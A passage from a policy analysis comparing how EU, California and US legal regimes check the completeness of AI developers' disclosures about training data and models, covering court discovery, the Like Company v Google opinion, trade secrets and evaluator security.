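Discovery still has limits as a check on completeness. Tarn's own staff and lawyers carry out the search, so a dishonest employee can hide a file. The publisher can ask only about matters relevant to its claim, which would probably exclude the laptop tests. Much of the evidence stays confidential, and the two sides may settle before the search is finished. Discovery in a large case can also cost millions of dollars.

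The publisher also needs enough evidence to bring a plausible claim, and courts in most of continental Europe offer much narrower powers to obtain further evidence. Lack of evidence was a problem in a recent case that Like Company brought against Google in Hungary over the chatbot Gemini's use of news articles. The Hungarian court sent four questions to the EU's Court of Justice. Szpunar (2026), one of the court's official advisers, gave his opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* on 3 November. He considered the two questions about training hypothetical, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles.

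Szpunar accepted the other two questions, about the chatbot's answers, because Gemini had presumably used the articles to produce those answers. The difference arises because anyone can ask a chatbot about a news story and keep the answer, but only Google can search its training data. A publisher may therefore be unable to prove that a developer used its work until it sees the developer's records, which it needs the lawsuit to obtain. The opinion is advisory, so the judges may decide otherwise.

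The Commission is considering ways to help publishers in this position. Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026) lists options from a consultation that closed on the day of Szpunar's opinion. They include duties to disclose evidence in court, better record-keeping, independent audits, and a presumption that a developer used the publisher's content. The presumption would be linked to the existing transparency duties, and the developer could rebut it with evidence. The Commission has not said which options it prefers.

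At present, a developer that keeps poor records of its data is harder to sue. A presumption of this kind would instead put that developer at a disadvantage, because it would struggle to show that a book was not in the data. A developer with a full and committed dataset could search it and produce the result. The publisher would still have to consider whether the search covered all the developer's data, so the presumption would work best with audits.

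### The four regimes compared

| Regime | Who may see what | Who answers for completeness | How it is checked | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission and its experts: documents, code, weights and live systems | The developer, even if its lawyers reply | Further requests, evaluations and, for some systems, inspections | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
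| EU Digital Services Act | Regulators: explanations of design and logic. Vetted researchers: data, and possibly code | The platform | Audits, regulators' questions and researchers' own studies | 1% of turnover for incomplete information; 6% for breaking the main duties |
| California's SB 53 | The public: documents with redactions. The state: incident reports | The developer | Mostly complaints and whistleblowers | $1 million |
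| US court discovery | The opposing side: anything relevant, with trade secrets under restrictions | The company and the lawyer who signs | Logs, questions under oath and challenges before a judge | No fixed limit; the company can lose the case |

Discovery provides the best check because the opposing side has a strong interest in finding what is missing and can challenge each gap, but it starts only after a dispute. The Commission can act earlier and examine more of the system, but it has no equivalent of the publisher's lawyers, who may spend months on one company's records.

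### Trade secrets and security

Developers object that compulsory disclosure puts their own and other people's secrets at risk. Martinez (2025) raises a practical version of this objection to SB 53. Developers often use other companies' confidential material under non-disclosure agreements, and the law lets them redact only the documents they publish. A developer who has to send a report to the state might therefore worry about breaking one of these agreements.

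The conflict between required disclosure and supplier confidentiality seems manageable for incident reports. They need to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model (Mayer Brown, 2025). A developer can usually provide this information without revealing a supplier's secrets, and it can draft future agreements to allow legally required disclosures.

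Under the AI Act, a company can't cite trade secrets as a reason to withhold the technical file from the AI Office, because Article 53 makes the file subject to confidentiality duties. If the Commission opens proceedings, it can require a company that claims confidentiality to justify the claim for each document, mark the redactions clearly and provide a description of each redacted piece that others may read. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. This gives developers a better incentive to describe redactions precisely than California's law does, because a developer who gives a vague description risks losing the protection.

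Security is the more serious objection, because an outside evaluator gives thieves another person to target. Switching off the developer's logs adds to the risk, since the developer uses them to notice intruders. The Commission's rules partly address this by requiring the Commission to assess an expert's security before appointing them and letting it switch off logs only as far as the evaluation requires. Evaluators could also work on the developer's premises and keep separate logs that the developer can't read.

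Another government may also object. The New Indian Express reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after US export-control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. If US law forbids a company from sharing a model, the Commission can't gain lawful access to it by threatening a fine.
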